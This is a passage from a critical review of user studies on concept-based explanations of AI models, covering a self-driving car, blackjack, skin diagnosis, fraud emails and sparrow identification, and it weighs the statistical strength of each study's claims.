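Kenny and colleagues put CW-Net, the concept layer described earlier, on a real car. They report three incidents on the road in which the driver had a wrong belief about the car and the explanations improved the driver's mental model. Three incidents can show that this is possible, but not how often it happens. One incident, involving parked vehicles, used the variant in which the displayed concepts did not feed into the driving decision. The researchers dropped a fourth scenario.

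In a follow-up online study, 120 people rated how much they agreed with a wrong belief about the car on a seven-point scale. On average, people who got CW-Net's explanations leaned slightly towards rejecting the belief (3.37), while those who got a generic explanation accepted it (5.46).

This is a large difference, but people can give up a wrong belief without acquiring the right one. If someone thinks a car stopped for traffic cones and a display shows "close to cyclist", they have a reason to abandon that belief whether or not the cyclist was the cause. A false explanation might therefore have had the same effect. A stronger test would be to ask people what the car would do next, or whether it would still stop if the cyclist weren't there.

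The concept classifier also had a precision of only 23%, meaning that only 23% of its detections were correct. This can happen even when a classifier is right most of the time. Suppose a cyclist is close to the car in 20 out of 1,000 moments, and the classifier detects 18 of them but also raises 60 false alarms. It is right in about 94% of all moments, but only 18 of the 78 detections the driver sees, or 23%, are correct.

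If a car brakes because its software falsely detects a cyclist, that detection can still be the true reason for braking. Displaying "close to cyclist" on an empty road would then be a very useful warning of the error, provided the driver knew that the display describes what the software detected and not what is on the road. The tests by Rountree and colleagues give another reason for caution, because the concepts that CW-Net detected were often not the ones that affected the car's controls.

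### Making decisions with a model's help

Other experiments test whether concepts help people get a task right. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a concept bottleneck model. The model scored concepts such as whether the player had an ace, then suggested a move. A move counted as correct if it matched a published strategy guide.

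Half of the participants used a model that was right 98.9% of the time in testing, and the others used one that was right 81.3% of the time. (The paper later gives these figures as 99.8% and 96.4%, but those are the models' accuracy on concepts.)

| | Suggested move only | Move and concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct moves with the accurate model | 84.6% | 91.0% |
| Correct moves with the inaccurate model | 78.1% | 81.4% |
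| Agreement with the accurate model | 79.8% | 84.5% |
| Agreement with the inaccurate model | 70.4% | 73.9% |

When Furby and colleagues combined the results for both models, they found a significant benefit from concepts (p = 0.042). But they used a one-tailed test, which tests only for improvement. A two-tailed test, which also allows for harm, would give a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual limit of 0.05. With only 13 people in each group, this is weak evidence. The paper's abstract reports no significant increase in accuracy, which fits the results for changing concepts but not the test of concepts alone.

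Even if the benefit is real, the concepts may just have persuaded people to follow good advice more often, as the agreement figures suggest. Someone who always followed the accurate model would have made nearly 99% of the recommended moves.

Furby and colleagues also asked 12 dermatology clinicians to diagnose skin conditions in ten photos using a different model. The model was right about seven of the photos, and the clinicians were right 78.3% of the time. All the clinicians saw concepts, so the experiment can't show whether the concepts helped.

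Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran much larger experiments. They asked 363 people to decide whether emails were fraudulent and 342 others to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. It used six concepts for each task, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds.

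| Help from the model | Correct on emails | Correct on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Suggested answer | 81% | 79% |
| Suggested answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Suggested answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Most of the improvement came when people saw the suggested answer. Adding concepts raised scores by another two to four percentage points, which was not a significant increase for either task. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 80%, only slightly less than people who saw concepts.

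The averages do not show how people's accuracy differed when the model was wrong. When it was wrong about an email, people who saw its concepts answered correctly 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its suggestion. When it was wrong about a sparrow, the published averages imply roughly 50% with concepts and 55% without. The sparrow difference is not significant, and rounding makes both figures uncertain.

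A likely reason is that most people know what a fraudulent email looks like. If the model fails to detect "time pressure" in a message that demands payment by noon, they can tell that something is wrong. Most people don't know which sparrow has a striped chest, so they can see the stripes but can't tell whether the model has identified the bird correctly. This fits Chen and colleagues' proof that explanations computed from the model alone help people spot errors only if people add knowledge of their own.

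### When people can change the concepts

In both studies, some participants could correct a concept and see whether the model's answer changed, but many never tried. Only 23 of the 52 blackjack players who had sliders used them, and about a third of the people in Bogani and colleagues' experiments never changed a concept, although they only had to click on it.

Participants were more likely to change wrong concepts than correct ones. In the sparrow experiment, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. The gap was smaller for emails, at 22% and 9%, probably because it is harder to say whether an email has an "operational tone" than whether a bird has a white throat. Most of the wrong concepts stayed wrong in both experiments.

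Using the sliders did not significantly improve blackjack players' accuracy. With the inaccurate model, players who used the sliders without any other aid made 84.3% of the recommended moves, compared with 75.7% for those who didn't use them. With the accurate model, slider users did slightly worse, at 83.8% compared with 86.6%.

Participants in the sparrow experiment who changed at least one concept were right 86% of the time, significantly more than the 79% for people who saw only the suggested answer. But this comparison leaves out everyone who ignored the controls, while the group that saw only the answer still includes its less interested members. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this, but they doubt that motivation explains the whole difference, because leaving out the same kind of people made no difference for emails. That result is only mildly reassuring, since careful people have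 more to gain when they can check a concept by looking at a photo. In the fairer comparison, which includes everyone, the difference was four percentage points and not significant.

Correcting concepts didn't reliably correct the model's answers either. In simulations by Koh and colleagues, replacing wrong concept values with the true ones improved the predictions. When people made the corrections in experiments by Furby and colleagues, the concept scores mostly became more accurate, but the model's answers usually didn't. The researchers suspect that the models weighted the concepts differently than people would. The sliders people used to adjust the concepts may have added to the problem, since it is unclear what setting "has an ace" to 0.6 means. Bogani and colleagues avoided this by only letting people switch concepts on or off.

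Furby and colleagues also interpret the clinicians' behaviour as a sign that they judged better when to trust the model. On the photos where clinicians used the sliders, they agreed with the model's first answer 65.6% of the time, which is close to its accuracy of 70%. But clinicians probably used the sliders because they already disagreed with the model, and an agreement rate close to the model's accuracy doesn't mean that they agreed with it when it was right.

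### Why the results disagree

The table shows the main comparisons. Higher scores are better except for the self-driving car, where a lower score means less agreement with a wrong belief.

| Experiment | What researchers measured | With concepts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | Predicting the agent's next action | 10.90 out of 16 | 8.53 with no explanation |
| Imaginary animals | Identifying relevant attributes | 32.2% | 80.8% with sorted pictures |
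| Scenes, 8 concepts | Label implied by the concepts people ticked | 64.8% | 60.0% with example photos |
| Self-driving car | Agreement with a wrong belief | 3.37 out of 7 | 5.46 with a generic explanation |
| Blackjack, accurate model | Choosing the recommended move | 91.0% | 84.6% with the suggested move |
| Blackjack, inaccurate model | Choosing the recommended move | 81.4% | 78.1% with the suggested move |
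| Emails | Spotting fraud | 83% | 81% with the suggested answer |
| Sparrows | Naming the species | 82% | 79% with the suggested answer |

Explanations look more helpful when they are compared with a weak alternative. In the StarCraft II experiment, the comparison group had only watched clips of the agent playing. Sixt and colleagues used a stronger comparison, 50 sorted pictures from which an attentive person can learn a lot about a classifier. It is also hard for an explanation to improve accuracy once people have seen the AI's answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved logic puzzles by themselves, then saw an AI's answer, and finally saw its explanation. Their accuracy rose when they saw the answer, but the explanation raised only their confidence. These were not concept explanations, but the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues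 found a similar pattern, with most of the improvement coming from the advice alone.

The accuracy of the model matters because people can improve their decisions just by following it more often. Suppose a blackjack player chooses the recommended move 74% of the time when playing alone, and an explanation persuades them to follow the model in another 10% of cases, picked at random. The expected gain is

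with the accurate model: 0.10 × (0.989 − 0.74) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

with the inaccurate model: 0.10 × (0.813 − 0.74) ≈ 0.7 percentage points

With a model that was right only 60% of the time, the player would lose 1.4 points. Persuasion alone would therefore help more with the accurate model, which is what Furby and colleagues found. Their result doesn't show whether players understood the model or just became more willing to follow it.

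Testing people without the model can show whether they learned from it or only followed its advice. According to Bogani and colleagues, Das and colleagues did this in 2023 with two game-like tasks. Participants played alone, then with help, then alone again. Those who had seen concept explanations improved more, so they must have learned something they could use without the model. But each group had only 15 people, and getting better at a game doesn't show that participants knew what caused the model's advice.

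The concepts also differed in quality. Bogani and colleagues chose bird photos in which all six concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand, whereas Sixt and colleagues' participants had to interpret highlighted regions that had no names. A product that uses hundreds of automatically discovered concepts would probably be closer to the second study.

Ratings of causal understanding don't help to settle the disagreement. On the System Causability Scale, blackjack players who had seen no explanations gave their models 0.74 and 0.71, almost as high as the 0.78 and 0.74 from players who had seen concepts. The players without explanations also gave average ratings of 3.15 and 3.38 out of 5 to the statement that the explanations had helped them understand causality. Volunteers in *Concepts from Representations* (2026) rated whether there was "a clear causal relationship" between an explanation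 and a prediction, but they saw only images that the model had classified correctly. A photo of a bird doesn't show whether its yellow belly caused the label, so a high rating means only that the connection seemed plausible to the volunteers.
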